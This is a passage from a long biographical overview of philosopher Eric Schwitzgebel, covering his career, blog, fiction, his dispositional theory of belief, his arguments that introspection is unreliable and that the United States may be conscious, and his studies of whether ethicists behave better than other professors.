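# Eric Schwitzgebel: his career and his work on belief, consciousness, ethicists and AI

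## Education, career and The Splintered Mind

Eric Schwitzgebel is a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, who writes about the mind, moral behavior and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He argues that people know little about their own experience, even while they are having it. He and several collaborators measured whether professional ethicists behave better than other professors and found that on average they do not. Since 2015 he has also published on whether AI systems could be conscious and what rights they might have. He also writes a blog, The Splintered Mind, as well as newspaper essays and science fiction.

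Consciousness, also called phenomenal consciousness, means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Introspection is learning about one's own current mental states by attending to them. Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests count morally for its own sake.

Schwitzgebel prefers to define consciousness by pointing to examples. In UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), he lists visual experience, a pain in the toe, emotions and tunes in the head, and says that consciousness is the obvious property they all have in common. Schwitzgebel (2020) argued on the blog that the shared use of the word does not require experience to be irreducible or beyond doubt. A definition that included certainty would settle in advance whether people can be wrong about their experience, which is the question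 he has pursued for most of his career.

### Stanford, Berkeley and Riverside

Schwitzgebel earned a BA in philosophy from Stanford in 1990 and a PhD from Berkeley in 1997. His supervisors were the philosopher of science Elisabeth Lloyd, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher of mind and language John Searle, according to his profile on the website of the interview series *Closer to Truth*.

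His dissertation, *Words about Young Minds* (Schwitzgebel, 1997), reflects that mixed committee. In it, he took three concepts that psychologists use when they study children (theory, representation and belief) and asked which understanding of each would best serve the research.

Psychologists were then debating whether young children learn about the world by replacing one theory with another, roughly as scientists do. Schwitzgebel set aside the two standard accounts of theories in philosophy of science because it is implausible that small children use the formal structures those accounts require. He proposed connecting theories with a kind of curiosity that leads people to seek an explanation and subsides when they get one. On his proposal, psychologists who want to show that children have theories should look for the patterns of emotion and arousal that go with that curiosity.

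He distinguished two senses of "representation" that he thought both fields had confused. In one sense, a representation is anything with a content that a sentence could express. In the other, it must also have the function of indicating how the world is. A desire for rain is a representation only in the first sense, because its function is not to indicate the weather. He argued that the confusion had harmed research on how children come to understand minds, and suggested experiments that would make sense once the two senses were separated.

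More than half of the dissertation concerns belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson had claimed that creatures without language, including human infants, cannot have beliefs. Schwitzgebel objected at length and defended a dispositional account, in which believing something means being prone to act, think and feel in certain ways. He still defends a version of this account.

His early papers suggest that this training shaped his later practice, though we can only infer how much. With Gopnik he wrote a 1998 chapter on the role of philosophical intuition in empirical psychology, and in 1999 he published on children's beliefs and theories in journals of psychology and science education. Later he worked with psychologists, including Sonja Lyubomirsky, on questionnaires for life satisfaction and well-being. When Leboeuf asked him in *Eric Schwitzgebel* what philosophy is, he answered with Gopnik's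 phrase "very theoretical anything" and added that philosophy is an approach with no subject area of its own, a view that gives him little reason to leave empirical work to other fields.

He has been at Riverside since finishing the doctorate. In March 2011 the Australian National University voted to offer him a position at the rank of Professor, according to *ANU Votes Senior Offer to UC Riverside's Schwitzgebel* (2011) on Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession. He stayed at Riverside. He was Mellon Dean's Professor at the university's Center for Ideas and Society for 2020–2021, according to the UCR Philosophy Department's *Department News*. His faculty page lists his current titles as Distinguished Professor of Philosophy and University of California MacArthur Foundation Chair.

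In September 2026 his college gave him its research award. The citation, quoted in Inside UCR's *Designer, philosopher, psychologist recognized for excellence* (2026), credits him with more than $930,000 in grants and calls that rare in philosophy. The journals it names appear in his publication record: *Noûs* in 2002, 2013 and 2017, *Philosophical Review* in 2008, and *Mind* in 2009.

Classical Chinese philosophy has been part of Schwitzgebel's work from the beginning. The earliest paper on his list, from 1996, is about the ancient philosopher Zhuangzi's skepticism and attitude toward language. A 2007 article compares the Confucians Mencius and Xunzi with Hobbes and Rousseau on human nature and moral education, and two more papers on Zhuangzi followed in 2018 and 2019. Zhuangzi is his favorite philosopher. In an *APA Member Interview* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he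 said the reasons include Zhuangzi's humor and self-doubt.

### The books

Schwitzgebel has published five books, one of them with a coauthor:

- *Describing Inner Experience? Proponent Meets Skeptic* (2007), with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, is a debate about how far to trust people's reports of their inner lives.
- *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2011) makes the case that people know their own stream of experience poorly.
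- *A Theory of Jerks and Other Philosophical Misadventures* (2019) collects revised blog posts and popular articles. The title essay defines a jerk as someone who culpably fails to appreciate the perspectives of the people around him.
- *The Weirdness of the World* (2024) argues, in the words of Schwitzgebel's own *Summary of The Weirdness of the World* (2026), that about consciousness and cosmology "something both bizarre and dubious must be true".
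- *AI and Consciousness* (2026) is a short book from Cambridge University Press. Schwitzgebel (2026), announcing *AI and Consciousness* on the blog in August, put its thesis briefly: nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will soon be conscious.

Another book, *Humanlike: The Case for AI Rights*, is under contract with Princeton University Press, as UCR Magazine reported in November 2026.

He put drafts of his first four books online a year or two before each came out. After the 2007 book was published, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted an issue to ten commentaries on it, and he and Hurlburt replied in about a hundred pages.

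### The blog as a research tool

The Splintered Mind began in April 2006, when many academics kept blogs, and has outlasted most of them. In *Twenty Years of The Splintered Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes his routine as one idea a week in about a thousand words. He published 60 posts in 2025. He now mirrors the blog on the newsletter platform Substack, and reads comments there, on the original site and on social media.

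Schwitzgebel keeps up the blog mostly because it helps his research. A journal article is too narrow and too large a commitment for a new idea, while a conversation leaves no record and depends on who is free. A post sits between the two. It also brings comments from people who would never referee one of his papers, and some of them know relevant work that he has missed. Blogging also makes him write for readers outside his specialty. He thinks that writing only for experts makes it easy to overlook assumptions they all share.

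Other philosophers also write for The Splintered Mind. Its sidebar names 21 past guest bloggers, including Joshua Rust and Brad Cokelet, who have also coauthored studies of moral behavior with Schwitzgebel. Ichikawa (2007) wrote *A Priori Metaphysical Possibility* near the end of a few weeks as a guest blogger. Shevlin's *Guest blogs for The Splintered Mind* lists six posts from a single summer, on subjects ranging from toddler tantrums to the late arrival of time travel in fiction.

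Some posts on *The Splintered Mind* present research in progress. In November 2006 Schwitzgebel posted a count of the most-cited books on ethics, and on mind and language, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard online reference. The count was probably groundwork for his 2009 paper on whether ethics books go missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books.

Blog readers have also supplied material for an experiment. In *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?*, Schwitzgebel (2024) recalls a contest that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran in 2020. Entrants had to write a philosophical argument that would lead online research participants to give a surprise bonus to charity more often than a control group did. The rules excluded stories, graphics, vivid descriptions and mentions of particular real people or events. The organizers received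 90 entries, most of them from philosophers, psychologists and behavioral economists but some from other readers of the blog, and selected 20. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues had already tried to write such arguments and failed. An open call was a sensible next step because the three of them might simply have been bad at the task.

Schwitzgebel's blog ideas can take years to become journal articles. For *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, the 2018 draft of his book on jerks, he chose a few dozen pieces from the eleven hundred posts and popular articles he had published since 2006. One of them, "Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Love", contrasts two ways of coming to care about strangers. The familiar way, close to the golden rule, is to imagine being in the stranger's position. The other, which comes from Mencius, is to start from the concern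 you already feel for people close to you and extend it to others whose situation is similar. The first begins with self-interest and the second with existing affection, so they may differ in how well they work and in what they assume about people. In 2025 Schwitzgebel published the idea as an article in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, changing "Love" to "Concern" in the title and adding the subtitle "Empirical and Ethical Differences".

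Schwitzgebel develops other projects on the blog itself. Since at least 2010 he has drawn what he calls discussion arcs, which show how often a philosopher's name appears in the titles, abstracts and keywords of philosophy journals in each period. He compares these counts with the frequency of common philosophical words to correct for the growth of the literature. In *Age and Fame in Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel (2026) used the arcs to test a hunch that philosophers have their greatest influence between the ages of about 55 and 70.

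He chose the 25 philosophers born between 1900 and 1945 whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites most, excluding surnames, such as Lewis and Williams, that too many other people share. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, peaked at 1.05% in the early 1990s and has since fallen to 0.09%, about a twelfth of that. The political philosopher John Rawls peaked at only 2.7 times his current rate, though his peak came earlier. Both peaked in their late fifties, as the hypothesis predicts. There are many exceptions, including Karl Popper, who peaked in his late seventies, and Saul Kripke, Robert Nozick and Schwitzgebel's own supervisor Searle, who peaked at around 40. Discussion of Elizabeth Anscombe reached an early peak in the 1960s and has been rising again for decades.

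The evidence is only suggestive. Schwitzgebel himself notes that abstracts are longer and more common in the later part of the database, and that he may have overcorrected for this, which could explain why younger philosophers seem to peak lower. The choice of names is also a problem, because an encyclopedia that people are still updating will favor authors who are still under discussion, and they are more likely to have peaked late. Younger philosophers have had less time to decline, too. Still, the method is simple enough for readers to repeat with other names. Schwitzgebel has also co-written journal papers that use similar counts, on women in philosophy (2017) and on how rarely English-language philosophers cite work in other languages (2018).

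### Fiction as philosophy

Schwitzgebel's first published story, "Reinstalling Eden", written with the novelist R. Scott Bakker, appeared in *Nature* in 2013. His faculty page lists 15 stories up to 2025, five of them in the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, and some have appeared in Chinese or Hungarian translation. He also publishes an annual ranking of science fiction and fantasy magazines. According to his author page at the fiction podcast Escape Pod, he is a cooperating member of Riverside's program in speculative fiction.

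In *On Crazyism, Jerkitude, Garden Snails and Other Philosophical Puzzles*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Schwitzgebel whether writing fiction meant that philosophy did not satisfy him. Schwitzgebel rejected the contrast, saying that a thought experiment is already a very short fiction and that a full story takes it further. He argued that people reason badly about abstractions. Many fail the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, when it is presented abstractly. They do better with particular cases that engage their emotions and their sense of how other people behave. In his view, a story therefore gives the mind much more to work with than an abstract question such as whether one should maximize good consequences.

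Schwitzgebel explores some problems in both essays and fiction. In one essay, he argues that most philosophical theories of consciousness imply that the United States has its own stream of experience. His stories imagine group minds that arise through hypnotically induced memories or through millions of monkeys trading gold foil. In fiction he can start with an invented group instead of existing theories, and readers can spend time with it before deciding whether it is conscious.

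Schwitzgebel sometimes concludes more from the psychological claim than it supports. A story can engage people more without leading them to a truer view, and a skilled writer can make a bad theory of mind feel right. He would probably reply that he seldom wants the reader to settle on a theory at all. In the Center for Ideas and Society's *Eric Schwitzgebel*, an interview from the pandemic, he says his projects aim to lay out the possible theories of the mind's place in the cosmos and to show that every viable one is bizarre and dubious. Fiction suits that aim better than it would suit proving a theory, since a story only has to make a possibility hard to dismiss.

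## Belief, introspection and theories of consciousness

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel explains belief in terms of the tendencies we expect a believer to have. For example, we expect someone who believes there is beer in the fridge to say so if the subject comes up, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if she finds none. We also expect her to draw obvious conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of tendencies the belief's dispositional stereotype. On his account, to believe something is just to match its stereotype well enough in the respects that matter at the time.

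No single tendency is essential to a belief. A miser may believe he has beer and still not offer it to a guest, and we excuse the lapse because his miserliness explains it. Similarly, we say that Los Angeles traffic slows at five o'clock without listing exceptions such as holidays and freak snowstorms. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates an excusable lapse from one that counts against having the belief, and he leaves the matter to practiced judgment. This protects the account from single counterexamples, but it may also make the account too hard to refute.

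The idea goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described believing that ice is thin as being prone to skate warily, to shudder and to warn other skaters. Philosophers who followed this line often hoped to replace talk of minds with talk of behavior. Their opponents responded with imaginary counterexamples, such as Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", who have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them at all. Schwitzgebel avoids the objection by also counting tendencies to feel and think, which the weather watchers still have. He therefore gives up on explaining the mind in nonmental terms.

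The account matters most when a person's tendencies conflict. In one example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely tells a friend at lunch that he doesn't, and she defends him when her husband worries. Yet she feels afraid when he comes home late with red eyes, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back.

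Schwitzgebel says that Geraldine is in between believing and not believing. In his view, once we have described which of the tendencies she has and which she lacks, there is nothing left to find out. A degree of confidence does not capture her state, because someone who is 60% sure of an election result is unsure all the time, whereas Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at 2 a.m. Saying that her belief switches does not explain what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) said the same of people who sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal and often act as if they were not.

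Geraldine is invented, so her case can provide evidence only through readers' reactions to it. If readers too find both "yes" and "no" wrong, that is evidence about the ordinary concept of belief, but not yet about how a mind like hers works.

### The case for stored beliefs

Schwitzgebel's opponents care more than he does about how the mind works. Representationalism about belief is the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and used in the right way. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) called it probably the dominant model in recent academic philosophy. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend it against him in detail.

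They would say that Geraldine has contradictory beliefs. On their view, the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores that need not agree, and what she does depends on which store she is drawing on at the moment. They accept that everyday yes-or-no answers about what people like her believe will often fail, but they attribute this to everyday talk and expect psychology to find a definite answer.

Some of their best evidence comes from a classic 1956 card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer errors than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the form of the representation, because people in the second group have to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they can act. A dispositionalist can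 say that believing the second instruction disposes people to sort slowly, but must still explain where that disposition comes from.

They make a similar point about causes. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass; something has to hit it. Likewise, a tendency to go to the fridge needs a mental event to trigger it. If that event is the activation of a representation, they think, the representation causes the behavior that we attribute to the belief.

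Schwitzgebel's reply is a chapter in *The Nature of Belief* (2026), a collection he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. He had posted part of it on the blog as *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). He argues against what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, the view that a belief normally requires a stored representation with exactly the belief's content, that the representation is either there or not, and that people act when particular beliefs interact with particular desires.

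Suppose Cynthia believes she has a few beers in the fridge. She presumably also believes that she has fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and so on without end, and it is implausible that she stores each of those beliefs separately. Even without the endless numbers, if we vary nine features of the situation, such as place, brand and price, and allow ten values for each, she has a billion slightly different beliefs about her beer. Storing just 1% of them would take ten million representations.

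The usual answer is that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and the rest are tacit, meaning she could quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that this credits people with beliefs they do not have. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows the rule can quickly work out that 112 is not (1 + 1 + 2 = 4). Most people do not believe this about 112 until they do the sum. He also doubts that anyone could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs are core.

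Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a test. Someone who stores the belief that there are eight planets should agree with that sentence faster than with "there are fewer than 127 planets", which they would have to infer. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate such a difference from the time it takes to process the sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly agree, since remembering an old password can take longer than working out something new. They predict only that stored beliefs will be quicker when everything else is equal, so the dispute is partly about whether an experiment can meet that condition.

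In the full chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel also raises a problem about causes. When Cynthia gets up for a beer, he argues, representationalists must hold that some exact subset of her billion beliefs about beer caused her to get up. He thinks looking for that subset is as hopeless as looking for the one sentence that truly states the cause of World War I.

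These arguments are strongest against a theory that gives each belief its own stored sentence. They are weaker against the claim that stored representations of some kind explain what people do, and they don't refute the card-sorting result. Schwitzgebel can accept that result, because he allows that the underlying machinery may be partly representational, but he objects to identifying a piece of that machinery with the belief. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could one day point to the very structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

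### How well people know their own experience

Schwitzgebel claims that people are poor judges of their own current experience, which even famous skeptics have usually exempted from doubt. This is more radical than claiming that people can misjudge their own beliefs, which would surprise few philosophers. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, a 2007 manuscript published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2008, he chooses conditions that should favor his opponents. He sets aside hidden motives, memories and hasty judgments, and asks how well calm, attentive people can tell what they are experiencing now.

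He starts with emotion, asking whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether there is more to the experience of anger than feelings in the body. People find such questions hard even after a lifetime of feeling angry, though they could immediately answer equally basic questions about a car. But finding a question hard doesn't show that someone is wrong about their experience, and this part of the argument depends largely on readers sharing his puzzlement.

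Schwitzgebel's evidence about vision is firmer. The eye detects fine detail only in a region of about one or two degrees, roughly the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people he asks say they see a wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to check this at home, in which a person stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card from the edge of their view toward the center. The card has to come very close to the center before they can tell a jack from a queen.

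The card trick shows that people overrate their eyesight, but it doesn't show that they misjudge their visual experience, since the brain might fill in what their eyes miss. So Schwitzgebel asks people to attend to parts of the scene they are not looking at directly. Most then conclude that only a tiny region of their visual experience is clear and that they had been mistaken. He suspects they made this mistake because they look straight at each thing they wonder about, so everything they check seems clear.

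Schwitzgebel is using introspection to correct introspection, which looks like a weakness. He answers that it does not matter which judgment was right, because people changed their minds about a basic feature of their experience, so careful reflection misled them either before the exercise or after it.

His third example is a disagreement among experts. At a summer seminar in Santa Cruz in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond the images and feelings that go with it. At the end, 17 said yes and 8 said no. Schwitzgebel argues that if introspection were as good as eyesight, they should have agreed about their thoughts as easily as they agreed about the seminar table.

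The vote may show only that the philosophers wanted more from introspection than it can give. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a post on the Brains blog, defends the middle position that introspection can supply premises for this debate but cannot settle it alone. Schwitzgebel considers a similar objection, that a car is not unreliable just because it overheats at 120 miles an hour. He replies that people report on such features of their experience with confidence, and apparently in the same way that they report a pain. He also asks what introspection does cover, if not these basic facts.

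He also considers whether everyone might be right because people's experiences differ. He finds this hard to believe when their bodies and behavior are so alike. Human livers vary, for example, but none is made of rubber. He compares thoughts that cannot be false, such as "I'm thinking", to saying "I'm speaking" aloud. In both cases the act makes the statement true, so getting it right takes no skill at observing the mind.

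Schwitzgebel grants that people rarely go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright color in the center of their view. He picked his examples partly because they are difficult, so they cannot show how often introspection fails overall. They do suggest that people can feel sure after careful reflection and still be wrong.

### Dreams, echoes and a beeper

Two of his earlier case studies use outside evidence. The Marginal Revolution blog post *We don’t know our own conscious experience* (2007) quotes his short summaries of both.

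In the 1950s, Americans commonly thought they dreamed mainly in black and white, while earlier and later writers on dreams assumed that dreams have color. Schwitzgebel linked the change to black-and-white film and television. People seem to have modeled their idea of a dream on the moving pictures they knew. When he repeated a 1942 questionnaire about six decades later, more students reported color. He and two colleagues then surveyed groups in China with different histories of exposure to color media. Those with longer exposure reported more color in their dreams.

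Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that many people were wrong about their dreams than that the dreams themselves changed with the movies. He also takes seriously the possibility that dreams have no color at all. But people report dreams from memory, so this case alone cannot show that they make mistakes about an experience while they are having it.

Echolocation avoids that problem. Both blind and sighted people can detect silent objects by the sound that bounces off them. In a 2000 paper, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon argued that people consciously experience echolocation but know this experience very poorly. Some blind people who were good at avoiding obstacles believed they felt them as pressure on the face, but they lost the ability when experimenters blocked their ears in the 1940s. A defender of introspection could reply that these people did feel something on their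 faces and were wrong only about which sense was helping them, but that would still be an error, though a smaller one.

Hurlburt, Schwitzgebel's coauthor on *Describing Inner Experience?*, thinks a better method can avoid much of the trouble. He gives a volunteer a beeper that goes off at random moments during the day. At each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it, and soon afterward an interviewer questions her closely about the notes. The random timing prevents her from choosing convenient examples, and the interview keeps her focused on one moment rather than on general theories about her mind.

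For the book, both men interviewed a volunteer they call Melanie. Hurlburt distrusts people's generalizations about their inner lives but thinks careful reports of single moments can be largely accurate. Schwitzgebel doubted many of those reports too, because nobody can compare them with the experience itself. He lists Melanie among people who believe they see a wide area clearly, which he considers a mistake. In the same manuscript, he says training or care might one day protect people from such errors, but he sees no robust scientific support for this yet.

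*Perplexities of Consciousness* extended the argument in 2011, and *Philosophical Studies* held a symposium on the book. In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, the commentator Declan Smithies was willing to grant that people are prone to ignorance and error about their experience, but he questioned what follows from this. He argued that a defender of Descartes can distinguish between having a good reason to believe something and being good at forming the belief. A person's pain might give her an excellent reason to believe that she is in pain even if she often misjudges her experience.

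Schwitzgebel makes his own case against Descartes at the end of the 2008 paper. If knowledge of the world had to rest on sound judgments about experience, he says, we would be in serious trouble, and he sees no reason to think that it does. He suspects that people more often reason from facts about the world to conclusions about their experience. He knows that his burrito has cheese in it, and partly infers from this that he must be having a cheesy taste. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we actually form our beliefs about the world from facts about experience, but less clearly an answer to a philosopher who is talking only about what justifies those beliefs.

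### Is the United States conscious?

If people's reports of their experience are this weak, theories of consciousness have to lean more heavily on general principles and on judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel followed some widely held principles to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who hold that people are conscious because their matter is organized in the right way, with no need for a soul. The argument, which came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015, runs roughly as follows:

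1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that evolved naturally and behave much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some such aliens could have bodies in scattered pieces, or consist of many smaller animals. So neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. What materialists think is special about brains is mainly that they process a great deal of information and use it to monitor themselves and respond flexibly to the world. The United States does this at least as well as a rabbit does.
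5. Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.

Two invented species support the third step. The supersquids think with nodes spread across a thousand limbs. They can detach these limbs and send them through the sea, using light signals to keep all the parts in communication. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no individual insect knows anything about Shakespeare. Anyone who met an anthead socially would take it to be conscious.

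For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel offers a rough calculation. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 100 trillion connections in total. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the total is again about 100 trillion. He does not derive that fraction from any measurement, so the match shows little more than that the country is not obviously short of information. He also points out that the country uses its information to count its own members in a census, state its positions to other countries, and watch for asteroids.

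The most direct way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that one conscious being can be part of another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this for pain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi built a version into his theory, in which only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Such rules also have odd results. Under Tononi's, a large enough election could in principle make the electorate conscious and every voter unconscious, and a single mail-in ballot could trigger the change without anyone noticing.

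In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) looked for a principle that would let materialists avoid concluding that the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not rule out consciousness in the groups that actually exist. He also objected that it looks ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members that seem irrelevant.

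David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, suggested a more promising way to resist the argument in correspondence, without endorsing it: perhaps the United States does clever things mostly because its citizens are clever, and only to a small extent because of how they are connected. If an anthead had two little people in its hump instead of insects, talking over what to do, few of us would credit it with a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit may also spot a snake mostly through the work of one subsystem, which then passes on the result, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. His answer shows that Chalmers's principle needs refining. But unlike a rabbit's visual system, which is not itself a rabbit, a citizen can already do most of what makes the country look intelligent.

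Materialists can also insist that consciousness requires neurons, but then they must deny that the antheads are conscious. Each such reply requires rejecting something that many people find obvious, and Schwitzgebel does not claim to know which of these beliefs to give up. He says he may have given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it is not, or a warning against theories that try to cover every possible mind.

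### Bizarre and dubious

*The Weirdness of the World* develops the warning into a general thesis that every theory of how minds fit into the cosmos is bizarre, because it conflicts sharply with common sense, and dubious, because we lack good grounds for preferring it to its rivals. Schwitzgebel introduces the idea with quantum mechanics. On one interpretation the world keeps splitting into near-copies, and on another, human observation changes what happens. The other interpretations are strange too, and we have no compelling reason to choose any one of them over the rest.

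He then argues that materialists face a similar choice about pain. If pain requires a particular kind of brain, aliens without one cannot feel it, even if they act as though they do. But a huge assembly of beer cans and wire could be in pain if all it takes is the right pattern of causes and effects. The standard ways to avoid both conclusions appeal to what is typical of a species or to its history. They imply that one creature might be in pain while another, physically identical to it, is not.

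People who believe in immaterial souls face the same difficulty. If souls are what make creatures conscious, then dogs feel nothing if only humans have souls, and bacteria are conscious if every organism has one. A line somewhere in between would sharply divide animals that differ only by degrees, and Schwitzgebel says that no one has made good sense of the alternative, that an animal could have 60% of a soul.

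Schwitzgebel also argues from history that no philosopher, Eastern or Western, has ever given an account of mind and body that fits common sense throughout. Even Thomas Reid, the 18th-century defender of common sense, held that physical objects need the action of souls to keep their shapes. Schwitzgebel thinks this happens because our ordinary opinions about mind and body contradict one another, so any consistent theory must reject some of them.

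The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* is to publish Edouard Machery's, Luke Roelofs's and Susan Schneider's critiques of the book, along with Schwitzgebel's reply. Jacob Barandes co-wrote part of the reply, because Machery criticizes a chapter that Barandes and Schwitzgebel wrote together.

Schwitzgebel agrees that bizarreness is weak evidence against a theory, since the claim that the Earth moves was once bizarre. The more controversial half of his thesis is that no one will be able to choose among the bizarre theories any time soon. He supports it partly by pointing out that we have no instrument that could tell a material world from an immaterial one. Most philosophers would accept that and still think that careful argument can make one theory much more probable than another. Schwitzgebel replies that such arguments usually end by rejecting some conclusion as too strange to believe, and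 if every theory has conclusions like that, the objection counts against all of them.

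## Do ethicists behave better? Observations, surveys and experiments

Schwitzgebel has spent years investigating whether studying ethics makes people behave better, a question researchers can partly answer by counting things. Aristotle wrote that we study ethics to become good, and Kant and Mill also expected moral reflection to help people act well. If they were right, the benefit should show in ethicists, the professional philosophers who specialize in ethics. Ethicists have reflected on morality for decades and may have cared more about it than other people to begin with.

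Skeptics included the judge Richard Posner, who argued that academic moral philosophy has little power to motivate anyone and mostly supplies rationalizations. Neither side had systematic data about ethicists until Schwitzgebel began collecting some in 2006, mostly with Joshua Rust, a philosopher at Stetson University. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel 2013) presents their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over people's moral opinions and conduct.

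### Missing library books

In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel compared how often ethics books and other philosophy books go missing from university libraries. Library records don't show who took a book, so he looked for books that hardly anyone but a specialist or an advanced student would borrow. He started with the books that the *Philosophical Review*, a leading journal, reviewed between 1990 and 2001, and had an ethics professor sort them into ethics and non-ethics. He then dropped older titles and any that appeared in five or more bibliographies in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, because nonspecialists might want those. This left 126 ethics titles, such as *Am I My Parents' Keeper?*, and 149 others, such as *Abstract Objects*.

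In the fall of 2006, he and a research assistant looked up every copy in 32 American and British library systems. They counted a book as missing if the library listed it as missing or if it was more than a year overdue, and they excluded books that the borrower had paid for. Of the books that were off the shelf, 66 of 778 ethics books were missing (8.5%), compared with 52 of 910 other books (5.7%). Among these books, ethics books were therefore about 50% more likely to be missing.

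Neither popularity nor age explains the gap, since readers had borrowed both kinds at nearly the same rate, about six copies per title, and the ethics books were slightly newer. Several philosophers suggested to Schwitzgebel that law students might be responsible, but ethics books were missing no more often from law libraries than from other libraries.

A second study looked at classics from before 1900 in the 13 American library systems. The ethics books were about twice as likely to be missing as the non-ethics books (16.7% against 8.4%). The rate was 31% for Mill's *Utilitarianism* and under 6% for Descartes's *Meditations*. Undergraduates borrow many of these books, so this result is weaker evidence about professors. Nietzsche's books, which attack conventional morality, went missing at about the same rate as the other ethics books.

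Schwitzgebel lists many other possible explanations. For example, readers may love ethics books more, keep them longer, or take them to the beach. He sees no particular reason to believe any of these, and he points out that if ethicists were more careful with books, some other factor would have to be strong enough to reverse the effect. This is a reasonable argument against the view that ethicists treat library books better, but only weak support for the view that they treat them worse. In the first study, the whole gap is about 22 books. Twelve libraries were missing more ethics books and six were missing more of the others, a split that could easily be due to chance.

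His own tentative explanation was that moral reasoning may improve behavior in some conditions and harm it in others, because someone who is good at it is also good at finding excuses. People might be tempted to make excuses for not returning a library book, for example, because the rule is a good one but following it is a nuisance.

### Votes, slammed doors and unpaid fees

A single result about books would mean little, so Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for other behavior they could count. For a 2010 paper, they searched voting records in five American states, assuming that voting is a civic duty. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all voted about 1.1 times a year. Political scientists voted more often, which suggests that the records were good enough to reveal differences between groups.

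They also watched audiences at meetings of the American Philosophical Association (APA) for a 2012 paper on courtesy. For a 2013 paper, Schwitzgebel checked which of the people on the program of one APA division had paid their registration fees. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring these results together with others:

| Conduct | Ethicists or ethics sessions | Other philosophers or sessions |
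|---|---|---|
| Let the door slam during a talk | 18% | 24% |
| Left a cup behind | 17% | 18% |
| Left trash behind | 12% | 12% |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% |
| Belonged to the APA | 62% | 62% |
| Replied to an email that seemed to come from a student | 62% | 59% |

None of these differences is clearly more than chance. The difference in door slamming comes closest, but it disappears when we compare typical sessions instead of total slams. People at sessions on environmental ethics left less trash than others, but that result rests on only 67 people, two of whom left some.

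### What professors say and what they do

Most philosophers don't seem to think ethicists behave better than other philosophers. At an APA meeting in 2007, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked passersby to compare the two groups, and 35% said ethicists behave better, 46% said about the same and 19% said worse. They asked another group to rate two particular colleagues, an ethicist and a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology, selected alphabetically so that respondents couldn't pick a favorite example. In this group, 44% rated the ethicist higher and 30% rated the ethicist lower. This is the most favorable result for ethicists in their data, although it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

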